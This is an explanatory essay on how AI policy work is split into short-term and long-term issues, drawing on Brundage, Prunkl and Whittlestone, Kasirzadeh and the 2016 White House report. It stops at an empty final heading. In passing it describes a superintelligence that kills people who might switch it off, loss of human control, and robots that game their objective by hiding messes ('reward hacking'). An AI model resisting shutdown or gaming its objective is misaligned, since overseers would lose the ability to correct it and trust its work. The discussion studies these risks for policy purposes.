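# Short-Term and Long-Term AI Policy: What the Distinction Means and Where It Fails

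## What the terms short-term and long-term AI policy mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the study and practice of how a society makes decisions about AI. Governments, companies, universities and international bodies all make such decisions. People who work in the field often divide its questions into short-term and long-term. Short-term AI policy covers issues that society already faces, such as who pays when a driverless car hits someone. Long-term AI policy covers issues that will arise only, or mainly, when AI is far more advanced than it is now, such as how to keep control of a machine more capable than any person.

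Miles Brundage's 2017 *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* sets out a version of this distinction that later scholars have quoted and criticised. Brundage, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the guide for readers of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He called it "a useful preliminary distinction" but "not very solid".

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and timelines

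The AI of 2017 was narrow. A program that played chess, for example, could not read an X-ray. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI about as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. In *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, an interview about the guide, Robert Wiblin (2017) described AGI as a system that "could do most or all of the tasks humans could do". This definition is loose, because doing most human tasks is far from doing all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a tighter standard, under which an AI has to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. It gives the AI the kinds of tests that psychologists give people and turns the results into a score, with 100% as AGI.

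Superintelligence is further in the future. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) uses the word for general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" and able to transform technology and the economy very quickly. In the paper's scenario, cheap machines do almost all the work humans do now, including scientific research. Since that research would include work on AI, early versions might soon build better ones, and economic growth might speed up by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom and his co-authors assume this scenario for the sake of analysis and do not argue that it will happen.

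An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, usually given as probabilities over a range of years. Forecasters can differ because they expect progress at different speeds or have different milestones in mind, and often for both reasons. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes one forecast that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" will arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. It contrasts this with the view of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Some of that gap is disagreement about pace, but the forecasts also use different milestones, and the "geniuses" could exist for years before all remote work was automated.

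Brundage came to doubt that further forecasting of AGI timelines could help policy much. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), he argued that much of the easily gained value came from showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that forecasters had already shown this.

### Brundage's definitions and his reasons

In the guide, short-term AI policy concerns issues "society is grappling with today". Brundage's examples were liability for driverless cars, "relatively small-scale worker displacement", algorithmic bias (unfair treatment of some groups by software, for instance in loan decisions) and increasingly automated surveillance.

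Brundage counted an issue as long-term if it will "only arise at all" once AI has advanced far beyond its level "today", or if it already exists but will then arise "to a much greater extent". He added that this holds in particular if advances are rapid, and that the consequences will last a very long time. His examples were AI safety risks, meaning harm from powerful systems whose behaviour people fail to foresee or control, and geopolitical instability connected with human-level or superintelligent AI. In the interview with Wiblin, he said the two might combine, because a country or company that fears losing its lead has a reason to skimp on safety. He also classed most of what people call AI strategy as long-term, including the question of whether a few actors or many should have advanced AI.

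The distinction rested on what Brundage called the common view in 2017, that human-level AI was unlikely in the very near term but would transform society if it came. Someone who accepts both parts will suspect that people are neglecting a large problem because it looks distant, as Brundage thought they were. He estimated that less than 10% of all AI policy work was specifically about highly capable future systems, while work on issues like driverless cars and drones was larger and growing faster. He gave no count to support the estimate, though the guide's "nearly comprehensive" list of places doing serious long-term research has only eight entries. He also thought the long-term issues had much higher stakes and had received less developed thinking, so one more able person could expect to achieve more by working on them.

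He saw value in short-term work. People working on an existing problem can be more confident that the problem is real and that their work helps. Such work also builds experience and credibility, and some of the same policy tools may later be useful for more powerful systems. But he doubted that most decisions about narrow AI would, in themselves, have extremely long-lasting effects.

"Long-term" describes when an issue arises, and the right time to work on it may be decades earlier. Brundage wanted people to start on the long-term questions immediately because solutions might take a long time to put in place, some questions are easier to settle before interests become entrenched, and nobody could rule out a sudden advance.

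Bostrom and colleagues give a different argument for separating short-term and long-term policy. They expect superintelligence to change how much weight familiar goals deserve, whatever a person's politics. If machines did nearly all the work, for example, a government could have reason to care about economic equality even more than it already does, or to worry about different kinds of inequality. Preventing catastrophe would also matter far more than it does in, say, the law on car accidents. If they are right, long-term policy needs its own analysis entirely because of what the machines can do, and would need that analysis even if superintelligence arrived next year.

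### The two caveats

Brundage's first caveat was that the issues he called long-term might arise sooner than many people expected. Experts disagreed widely about how long advanced AI would take, and the common estimate could be too long.

Brundage's second caveat was that the worst economic effects of AI might "take longer to materialize" than the safety problems. Severe job loss could therefore come after a dangerous superhuman machine, even though small-scale displacement is already on the short-term list and such a machine seems remote. He gave no reason for this order. One possible reason is that an economy takes years to reorganise around a new tool, while a single powerful system could do harm soon after somebody switches it on.

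If both caveats hold, the label "long-term" still means that an issue depends on very capable AI, but a reader cannot infer that the issue is far away, or even that it will come later than "short-term" issues.

### A narrow class and a very wide one

The "or" in the long-term definition matters a great deal, because few issues would qualify if each had to be one that "only arises at all" with much more advanced AI. Controlling a superintelligence would qualify, since none exists yet. The guide's second appendix raises another issue that probably would, which is what people would owe to AI workers if such systems came to matter morally and their owners could copy them cheaply, driving the workers' earnings down to the cost of hardware and power.

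If the long-term class includes every issue that arises "to a much greater extent" as AI advances, it covers almost everything, including most of Brundage's own short-term examples. He described surveillance as "increasingly automated", and better AI would presumably automate more of it. Worker displacement stays on the short-term side only because he limited it to "relatively small-scale" displacement. The same appendix describes a gradual loss of control, in which people hand more and more decisions to opaque systems that pursue poor substitutes for what people want. It suggests that discrimination by race or gender could be an early example, which would make bias, a standard short-term issue, the first stage of a long-term one. Driverless-car liability fits the short-term class best, because better driving should mean fewer crashes, although one could argue that responsibility gets harder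 to assign as machines act more independently.

The 10% estimate also makes sense only under a definition much closer to the narrow reading than to the wide one. Brundage was counting work *specifically concerned* with highly capable future systems, so inclusion depended on what researchers had in mind. A scholar of police surveillance in 2017 was studying an issue that advanced AI would greatly enlarge. Under the wide, literal reading of the definition, she was working on a long-term issue, but she would not have counted towards the 10%.

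"Much greater" may be meant to exclude ordinary growth, but nobody can measure in advance how much an issue will grow, and size may be the wrong thing to measure. In the interview with Wiblin, Brundage said it was unclear whether future issues would be "straightforward extensions" of present ones or bring "qualitatively different risks". That seems the better question to ask about each issue. A good surveillance law passed now can be extended to advanced surveillance if the issue remains the same in kind, but if it doesn't, the law may be useless and there is a reason for a separate long-term policy.

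### Issues in both classes and issues in neither

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, noticed that Brundage's two definitions rest on different tests. He defined the near-term class by *when* issues arise and the long-term class by *how capable* the technology is. Two tests of different things do not divide a field into two parts. They give four combinations:

| | Far more capable AI creates the issue or greatly enlarges it | Far more capable AI makes no great difference |
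|---|---|---|
| **Society faces it today** | Hacking with the help of AI | Liability for a driverless-car crash (arguably) |
| **Society does not face it yet** | Control of a superintelligence | Lasting inequality caused by present-day algorithms |

Hacking is both a short-term and a long-term issue. Brundage told Wiblin that by 2017 people were already using AI to detect cyber threats and find weaknesses in software. The guide also raises the question of what would happen if AI could find such weaknesses cheaply, reliably and more skillfully than humans. Another issue that spans both is openness, or how freely AI developers should publish their research and code. Brundage called it one of the biggest issues in both short-term and long-term policy. When Wiblin asked which side he spent more time on, he said he tried to focus on issues that span different time horizons, and went on to discuss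 security, economics and privacy.

An issue can fit neither label. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from the growing use of current algorithms could have long-lasting, even irreversible, consequences for inequality. This could happen without any advance in AI, so it is not long-term in Brundage's sense. It is not short-term either, because the entrenched inequality has not yet formed and so society is not grappling with it today. Society is grappling with algorithmic bias, but the inequality that bias could lead to needs a different remedy. A regulator can order a bank to reconsider an unfair loan decision this year, but that does little about a wealth gap that has been compounding for a generation. The example also casts some doubt on Brundage's view that decisions about narrow AI seldom have extremely long-lasting effects, though he claimed this only for most such decisions.

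Prunkl and Whittlestone identify other questions that fall between the short term and the long term. They ask what whole sectors might look like in five to ten years if current trends in AI continue, and what issues AI might raise once it is moderately better than today's but still well short of human level. They suspect that the two-way split has led researchers to neglect such questions, and they propose replacing it with four separate dimensions.

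### The moving "today"

Both definitions contain the word "today", which matters because the guide is old. 80,000 Hours now warns at the top of the page that the guide is over five years old and probably outdated.

Suppose first that "today" means 2017. The list of long-term issues is then fixed, and the label becomes outdated. A lawsuit in 2026 over a chatbot's bad advice might depend on abilities that no system had in 2017, and it would then count as a long-term issue even while a court was hearing it. This is odd, but Brundage's first caveat seems to require it. He wrote that "issues referred to here as long-term issues" might arise early, which makes sense only if an issue keeps its label after it arrives.

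Brundage's own forecasts show how quickly the label "long-term" can become outdated. In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, a December 2024 essay, he called it "almost certain" that developers would build and deploy AI better than humans in nearly every cognitive domain within the next few years, though he admitted that he had no airtight argument for this. Seven years after the guide, he expected the kind of AI that defined the long-term class to arrive within about one legislative term. He wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the United States by the end of 2025. He also drew a new distinction much like the old one. He wrote that fundamental thinking about policy should continue for the stages after superhuman AI exists, but no longer for immediate steps such as securing the systems against theft.

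Alternatively, "today" can mean whatever day the reader is living in. The labels then stay current, but an issue stops being long-term as soon as it arises, so nobody could ever point to a purely long-term issue that had come true. A government office responsible for long-term issues would have to hand over each one when it arose, perhaps along with the only staff who had studied it.

Experts disagree even about whether human-level AI has already arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that they describe three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and revolutionary discoveries of a kind few humans make. They hold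 that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the well-educated-adult standard to systems tested in 2025 and concludes that they fall short. That standard requires parity in every core ability, and the systems had serious deficits, notably in storing long-term memories. This result does not cover later systems. But the two conclusions differ mainly because the standards differ, so whether a policy question about human-level AI counts as short-term or long-term depends on the standard used.

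Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, object to what both labels ordinarily suggest. "Short-term" suggests a problem that will soon pass, but bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" suggests a problem that can wait, but they think failures to control AI may cause significant harm within a decade, if such failures have not already done so.

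## The 2020 proposal to split the distinction into four

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the mismatch in Brundage's definitions was common. They argued that researchers misunderstood each other because they were using two labels for four different things. They asked researchers to say which of the four they meant, not to stop sorting AI issues.

### Four dimensions behind two labels

They took definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" from earlier writing and looked at what each one measured. They found four dimensions, all of them matters of degree:

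- Capabilities: does the work concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the work cover effects of every size, or give priority to very large ones?

Besides Brundage's guide, their sources included a 2018 paper by Seth Baum on reconciling the two research factions, a 2019 comment by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* by Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), the introduction to a set of papers from the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles. The definitions rest on different dimensions, sometimes within a single work:

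| Work | "Near-term" rests on | "Long-term" rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Impacts (society faces the issue today) | Capabilities (much more advanced AI) |
| Baum, 2018 | Capabilities (existing and near-term AI) | Capabilities (radically transformative AI) |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Certainty (fairly clear players and parameters) | Certainty and impacts (later and less certain concerns) |
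| Parson and colleagues | Impacts (applications that exist or are about to) | Extremity (existential risks) |

Only Baum keeps to one dimension throughout. None of these authors defines near-term issues as minor, although a reader may take the term that way.

Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capabilities and impacts as two possible meanings of "near" and "long". Certainty and extremity are more like motives for choosing one kind of work over another. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, chose by extremity when it said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He did not see how anyone could work on that problem productively, since nobody has set foot there. His objection is mostly about certainty, and it would apply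 however bad overpopulation on Mars would be.

### Placing five issues on the plane

Prunkl and Whittlestone used the two readings of time as the axes of a plane and placed research groups on it. Capabilities run from left to right, starting with current systems, and impacts run from bottom to top, starting with immediate ones. The AI Now Institute in New York went in the bottom left corner, while Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI spanned the top. Prunkl and Whittlestone put most of their own research in the upper left, on the medium- and long-term effects of fairly modest AI, an area they chose because others had neglected it.

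Placing an issue means asking how capable AI must be before the issue arises, and how far ahead the effects lie.

Algorithmic bias belongs at the bottom left. Lenders already use software to decide on loans, and an applicant it wrongly rejects is harmed this year. This placement is hard to dispute as long as "bias" means unfair decisions about individuals.

Lasting inequality caused by the same software also belongs on the left, but much higher up. How high is open to dispute, because a court might stop the practice or lenders might replace the software before the damage compounds. Anyone who puts the issue near the top is predicting that such corrections will fail or come too late. The example also shows that the plane sorts effects rather than topics, since the same lending software appears on it twice.

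Autonomous weapons should be drawn as a large area covering most of the left side of the diagram and extending some way to the right. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention them among the usual near-term examples, while Parson and colleagues call them both an immediate concern and a larger future one. Their horizontal position varies because a drone that picks its own target needs only narrow AI, whereas a system that plans a whole campaign would need far more advanced AI. Their height varies because one wrongful strike is an immediate harm, but if two countries' automated border guns fired on each other by mistake and started a nuclear war, the effects would last for generations. That accident might need no better AI than the wrongful strike did.

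Large-scale job automation probably goes right of centre and somewhere in the middle vertically, though people will disagree about what counts as "large-scale". Someone who thinks firms have barely begun to use what existing systems can do will put it further left than someone who thinks mass automation requires AI that can do whole jobs unaided.

The "impacts" dimension combines when an effect starts with how long it lasts. Superintelligence goes at the far right by definition, and most people would also put it at the top. But if a company built it in 2028 and lost control of it within a week, the effects would begin soon and last forever, and a single vertical axis cannot show both. Prunkl and Whittlestone had listed start and duration separately in an earlier passage on what people conflate, but then combined them into one dimension. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, accept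 the four dimensions but ask separately how long the consequences of near-term issues will last. They seem right to do so, because the start of an effect sets the deadline for a policy, while its duration affects how much harm a mistake would do.

The horizontal axis starts at "current" AI. The meaning of "current" changes over time, as does that of "today" in Brundage's definitions, so a plot drawn in 2020 is misleading in 2026 unless it is dated.

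### Questions that the two labels hide

In 2019, Parson and colleagues saw most writing about AI's effects as falling into two clusters. The larger one dealt with existing or imminent applications, and the other with existential risk. The "wide gap" between them received less attention.

They described that gap without relying on dates. Current AI is mostly used in decisions that an identifiable person or organisation, such as a pharmacist, a stockbroker or a court, already makes, which they thought was a historical accident resulting from what companies could readily build and sell. The medium term begins when AI goes beyond such roles. It might do a familiar job on such a large scale that the people who now make the decisions lose their power. It might steer something that nobody steers at present, such as a market, where prices emerge from millions of separate choices. Or it might do things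 that no person or institution has ever been able to do. The medium term ends when AI directs itself and people no longer have substantial control over how it is used.

One of their examples is AI that manages economic activity on a larger scale than any company does today. This would be a new kind of problem, for example in competition law. An authority can fine firms that agree to fix prices, but it is not obvious whom it should fine if one system sets prices for a whole industry without any agreement among firms. Another of their examples is AI that takes over part of the work of legislatures, courts or elections.

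This account does not fit neatly on the plane, because neither axis measures how much depends on a system. Software that coordinates an industry need not be much more capable than software that manages one company's stock, but more depends on it.

In *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society* (2020), Baum proposed that the medium term matters both to people who favour attention to near-term AI and to those who favour attention to long-term AI, so it might give them something to work on together. He checked this against governance institutions, collective action, corporate AI development and the military, and found some support, though some cases were unclear.

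The two labels also hide long-lasting effects of AI that is not very advanced. Whittlestone returned to these effects as a co-author of *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), which defines long-term impacts as those felt by many future generations, without mentioning capability. The survey covers science, conflict, power, knowledge and values, and concludes that AI could have such impacts without reaching human level. One route it describes is accidental escalation between automated military systems. The survey reviews arguments and does not measure whether any present system is having such lasting effects.

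In the same year, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) followed Baum in using "long-term" for AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and used "near-term" for AI that exists or has a clear path to deployment. The same program could therefore be near-term AI in one paper and have long-term impacts in the other, and both papers would be right. Readers can tell that the papers don't contradict each other because both define their terms, which is most of what Prunkl and Whittlestone had asked for.

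### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

Prunkl and Whittlestone use a dispute from 2016 to show what happens when people leave their terms undefined. That September, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. He was arguing against Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and he based his case on a one-question survey. According to AI Impacts' page *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AI researchers' association AAAI asked 193 of its fellows when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

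In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. He was concerned with what a superintelligence might do and why people should prepare well in advance. Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was therefore counted among the experts who were not worried. He and Allan Dafoe wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

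They were right about the survey, because Etzioni used data about when superintelligence would arrive to draw a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. But the arrival date does have some bearing on what people should do now. If superintelligence is a century away, research done today may be useless, because nobody knows what the systems will look like. Etzioni may have had something like this in mind. An Inverse article that presented malevolent AI as neither urgent nor imminent quoted him as calling it "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more. But his survey could not have established that superintelligence was that far away, since the answer "more than 25 years" covers both a fellow who expected it in 26 years and one who expected it in 500.

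Prunkl and Whittlestone read the disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom as one about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risks at that time. Work is tractable if it has a reasonable chance of achieving something. Tractability is not one of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, although they discuss it among the beliefs behind people's priorities. Two people could agree about capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity and still disagree about whether to start now. Stix and Maas address this gap by asking how much influence anyone has today over policies that will matter much later. They doubt that many people firmly believe there is none, and they suspect that current policy work will stay useful for longer than sceptics assume.

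Some people still argue that AI risk is less urgent because it is distant. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, attributes this view to two speakers. Five speakers argued instead that other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens, were more credible or nearly certain. An earlier date for superintelligence would not by itself answer this second argument, which compares probabilities.

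### Costs of using four dimensions

A government can set up a short-term team and a long-term team. Rating each issue high or low on four dimensions would produce 16 possible combinations, and adding duration and leverage would make 64, too many for any office to organise itself around. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask only that researchers say whether "near-term" and "long-term" refer to capabilities or impacts, state the assumptions behind their priorities, and find out what motivates people who choose different ones. This takes a few sentences per paper. It is good advice for writers, but it doesn't cover how a minister should divide a budget.

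They concede that the dimensions are not independent. Very large effects tend to be speculative, so someone who gives priority to extremity usually has to accept less certainty. If all four always rose and fell together, two labels would be enough, so the case for splitting the distinction depends on the exceptions. Plausible ones include lasting inequality from present systems and an accidental war between automated weapons. There are probably enough exceptions to justify using four dimensions in research, where neglecting a question can do harm, though the old labels may do for a quick description of somebody's job.

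Policymakers need to be particularly careful when they use certainty to set priorities. Parson and colleagues describe an old dilemma in governing technology. Early on, a government can still change a technology's course but does not know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users depend on the technology and resist changes to it. A government that always prefers well-understood problems will therefore tend to address each one when it is hardest to fix.

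Placing an issue also requires a forecast. Prunkl and Whittlestone admit that people will have to make assumptions about questions nobody can answer well yet, and they hope the resulting debate will be productive. It might be productive among researchers, but a legislator has to vote on a particular day, even if the debate is unresolved.

Experts can estimate some of the dimensions numerically. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and recorded severity separately from the likelihood of catastrophic harm. False or misleading information, which most people would call a short-term issue, received a mean severity of 3.44 out of 5 and a 12.8% likelihood of catastrophic harm, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. Experts therefore do not consider this everyday problem minor. The interval covers only the uncertainty in the group's estimate,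 and the group could still be wrong. Respondents also considered a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, so estimates like these partly depend on the policies they are supposed to inform.

Stix and Maas suggest a way to avoid much of this work. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a rule but not on the reasons for it. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent. The method suits urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement can't be resolved soon. Someone who objects to police facial recognition and someone who fears a permanent dictatorship run by advanced AI could both vote for the same limit on surveillance without having to place surveillance anywhere on a plane. The method helps less when they want to spend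 the same budget on different things.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Even six or more ratings would treat issues one at a time, but the worst outcome could arguably come from issues acting together. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI might cause human extinction or an irreversible decline. In the decisive kind, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills people because they might switch it off or because it can use their atoms. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

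In the decisive case, a single system starts the damage, its influence reaches almost every part of society, and each resource it takes makes it better at taking more. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb one part of society, and the disturbances reinforce one another. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. As these loops continue, society gets worse at correcting itself.

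Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story about 2040, in which a blackout brings down a society that might have survived it in better condition. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and insecure household devices give criminals a huge network of machines to attack with. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who trust no source of information, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

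A panel that rated fake videos, insecure refrigerators and job losses separately might give each a low score for extremity and miss the danger completely. Any scheme that sorts issues one by one has this weakness, whether it uses two labels or four dimensions. The story also starts with standard short-term issues and ends in a disaster that people would usually call long-term. The AI in it maintains and improves itself and helps people with little expertise make deadlier pathogens, so the story does not show that present systems are enough to cause such a disaster.

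Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. This example supports her claim about how fast a shock can spread, but gives less support to the claim that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She answers that the complexity makes the model more realistic, and that monitoring could pick up early warnings. But she leaves others to set the critical thresholds and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis. For now, the hypothesis describes a possible route to catastrophe, but she doesn't estimate how likely it is.

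The idea of a slow catastrophe is older than her hypothesis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) places the hypothesis alongside a scenario that Bostrom called a "whimper" in 2002, in which human potential or values erode over a long time and near-term choices may decide whether the erosion becomes inevitable. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses her hypothesis to argue that effects on workers "may seem short-term" but could cascade into something catastrophic. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies a broader notion of accumulative risk to everyday use of AI, where harm may build up through repeated interactions even though no single one clearly breaks a rule. It presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that every system follows this path.

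Kasirzadeh wants different institutions for decisive and accumulative risk. For decisive risk, she recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the whole banking system. She thinks a government can and should have both. To decide what each body should watch, the government would need to know how the harm builds up, and a forecast of when it will arrive would not provide that.

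## The United States government on superintelligence, 2016 and 2026

In October 2016, the year before Brundage's guide, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies for the White House, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council thought superintelligence was too remote to have much effect on policy. By late 2026 a different administration was putting "Super Intelligence" in the names of its offices, but like the 2016 administration, it had decided against restraining AI by law.

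### What the 2016 report concluded

In the covering letter, President Obama's science adviser John Holdren and his chief technology officer Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years, that is, before October 2036. The council saw a "broad chasm" between the narrow programs of the time and General AI, its term for human-level AI, and agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". The council thought it prudent to give the possibility "some attention", but not to make it the main driver of policy.

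The council also cited evidence that pointed to earlier dates. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, half the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. If "very unlikely" in the covering letter means less than 10%, a researcher who gave 50% for 2040 could agree with the letter only by assigning more than 40 percentage points to the four years after 2036. Many respondents probably disagreed with the letter, so "consensus" was too strong a word.

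The council called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain", with reason. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put General AI within 20 years of the prediction. Another review found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. But that finding is an equally good reason to doubt a confident forecast that something will not happen for 20 years.

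The council still recommended that a subcommittee track milestones in AI and report to senior officials, that companies warn the government when a milestone was near, and that the government fund long-term research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worried about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* and singled out the recommendation on long-term research.

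### The argument that policy would be the same either way

The council gave a second reason for its conclusion, besides the distance of General AI. It held that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The argument can be set out like this:

1. If the fears about superintelligence are justified, the government should now tackle the security, privacy and safety risks of existing AI, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and their challenges.
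2. If the fears are not justified, the government should do almost exactly the same.
3. A government can set a question aside when every answer to it would lead to the same decision.
4. So long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy.

The council left the third step unstated, and few people would dispute it. The argument depends on the first two.

The best argument for focusing on present problems is that this work builds the ability to handle later ones. Some of the comments that outside experts sent the White House in 2016, which MIRI excerpted, support this. Alex Kozak of X, Google's former research division, wanted research on cleaning robots that hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed the same fault, called "reward hacking", among four research topics relevant to long-term concerns. A laboratory that fixes this fault in a household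 robot may learn something that also applies to a much more powerful machine. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, went further, saying that losing control of an AI system was "no different from" losing control of any other autonomous system, and he wanted AI safety to borrow from existing safety engineering. The same reasoning applies to staff, since an agency that has inspected driverless cars for ten years will have people who know how to question a manufacturer and read its test results.

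Andrew Critch of MIRI gave a reason to doubt this in his submission. Researchers had made fast progress by building a system and seeing what happened, but he thought nobody should approach a superintelligent machine that way. Its developers would need to look for possible failures in advance, as computer security experts do when they try to break into their own systems. If Critch was right, experience with present systems could even teach the wrong habits. This is Brundage's question of whether future risks extend present ones or differ in kind. The first premise assumes that they mostly extend them.

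The second premise has a smaller problem. A government that was sure the fears were baseless would have little reason to study how to manage the challenges of superintelligence, so the council's list already included some precautions against the danger it was setting aside. The word "almost" allows for this difference as long as the precautions are minor.

### When preparation pays

When preparing for superintelligence is not cheap, whether it is worth the money depends on the size of the loss it could avert and the probability that it does so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparation adds 1 unit to what the government would spend on present risks alone, and that with probability *p* it averts a loss of 50 units. The expected saving is 50 × *p*, so preparation pays when *p* exceeds 2%. If *p* is 10%, the government spends 1 extra unit to save an expected 5, but if *p* is 1%, the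 expected saving is only 0.5.

An official who thinks *p* is 10% should therefore prepare, and one who thinks it is 0.1% should not. They would choose the same policy if preparation were free or if both put *p* below 2%. They would also agree if both put it above 2%, but then long-term concerns would be driving the policy, which the council said they should not do.

The claim about building capacity implies that present benefits offset nearly all the cost of preparation. The threshold falls to 1% if they offset half the cost, and disappears if they offset all of it. The claim is plausible for research on reward hacking, since a robot that hides its messes is a nuisance today, but less plausible for something like secure facilities built to hold systems that do not yet exist.

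The probability *p* that preparation averts the loss is the product of three probabilities: that human-level AI arrives, that it then causes the loss if nobody prepares, and that the preparation works. The survey's 50% estimates only the first. With invented values of 10% for the second and 50% for the third, *p* is 2.5%, just above the threshold. If the second is 5% instead, *p* is 1.25%, too low to justify preparation. An official in 2016 could reasonably have decided for or against it, and the council did not publish an estimate of any of the three.

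The size of the loss matters as much. Someone who fears human extinction might put the loss at 5,000 units, which would make the threshold 0.02%. A sceptic can fairly object that this method would let anyone set the budget by telling a sufficiently terrible story. But that is an objection to acting on tiny probabilities, and anyone who makes it has already accepted that the fears would change the policy if they were likely enough.

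### Lead time and choices that are hard to reverse

The council could answer that the government should watch for milestones now and prepare when they appeared. Obama took this view in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted. He thought it prudent to look for signs that general intelligence was approaching, and expected that if it was three or five decades away, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and "figure it out".

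Waiting works only if the warning period is longer than the lead time, which is the number of years between starting work on a policy and having it in force. Suppose it takes eight years to agree on safety standards, pass a law and train inspectors. If work starts only when an unmistakable milestone appears, three years before human-level AI, the country will have human-level AI for five years without the protection it wanted. According to the council's report, researchers had told the White House that major advances in computer science took 15 years or more to go from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If that also holds for safety methods, work on a method needed in 2040 had to begin by 2025. This supports the council's call for long-term research, but it also means that the work could not be left to later generations.

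The warning might also be hard to recognise. The council noted that competition could make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. The researchers it consulted disagreed about which milestones to watch for. Some expected a single system to take on broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others expected one method to replace several specialised ones, or a solution to a technical problem such as transfer learning, which is using what was learned from one task to learn another faster. Language models have arguably passed the last two milestones, since a single model can translate, write programs and compose poems. Yet experts still disagree about whether these models are at human level, so passing a milestone has not settled when to act.

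Some decisions cannot wait, because they are hard to undo. A company that keeps a model's files private this year can publish them next year, but it can't recall the copies once they are out. An official who suspects that later models might be dangerous has a reason to ask for a delay, even if *p* is low, because it gives everyone time to find out more. Without that suspicion, the official would see only the drawbacks of waiting. The argument is fairly sound for driverless cars, drones and similar matters, which the 2016 report largely dealt with, because a regulator can tighten a bad rule after a year or two. It is weakest where a policy takes many years to prepare or a mistake is permanent, which are the cases where people most wanted long-term policy.

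### What the government did in 2026

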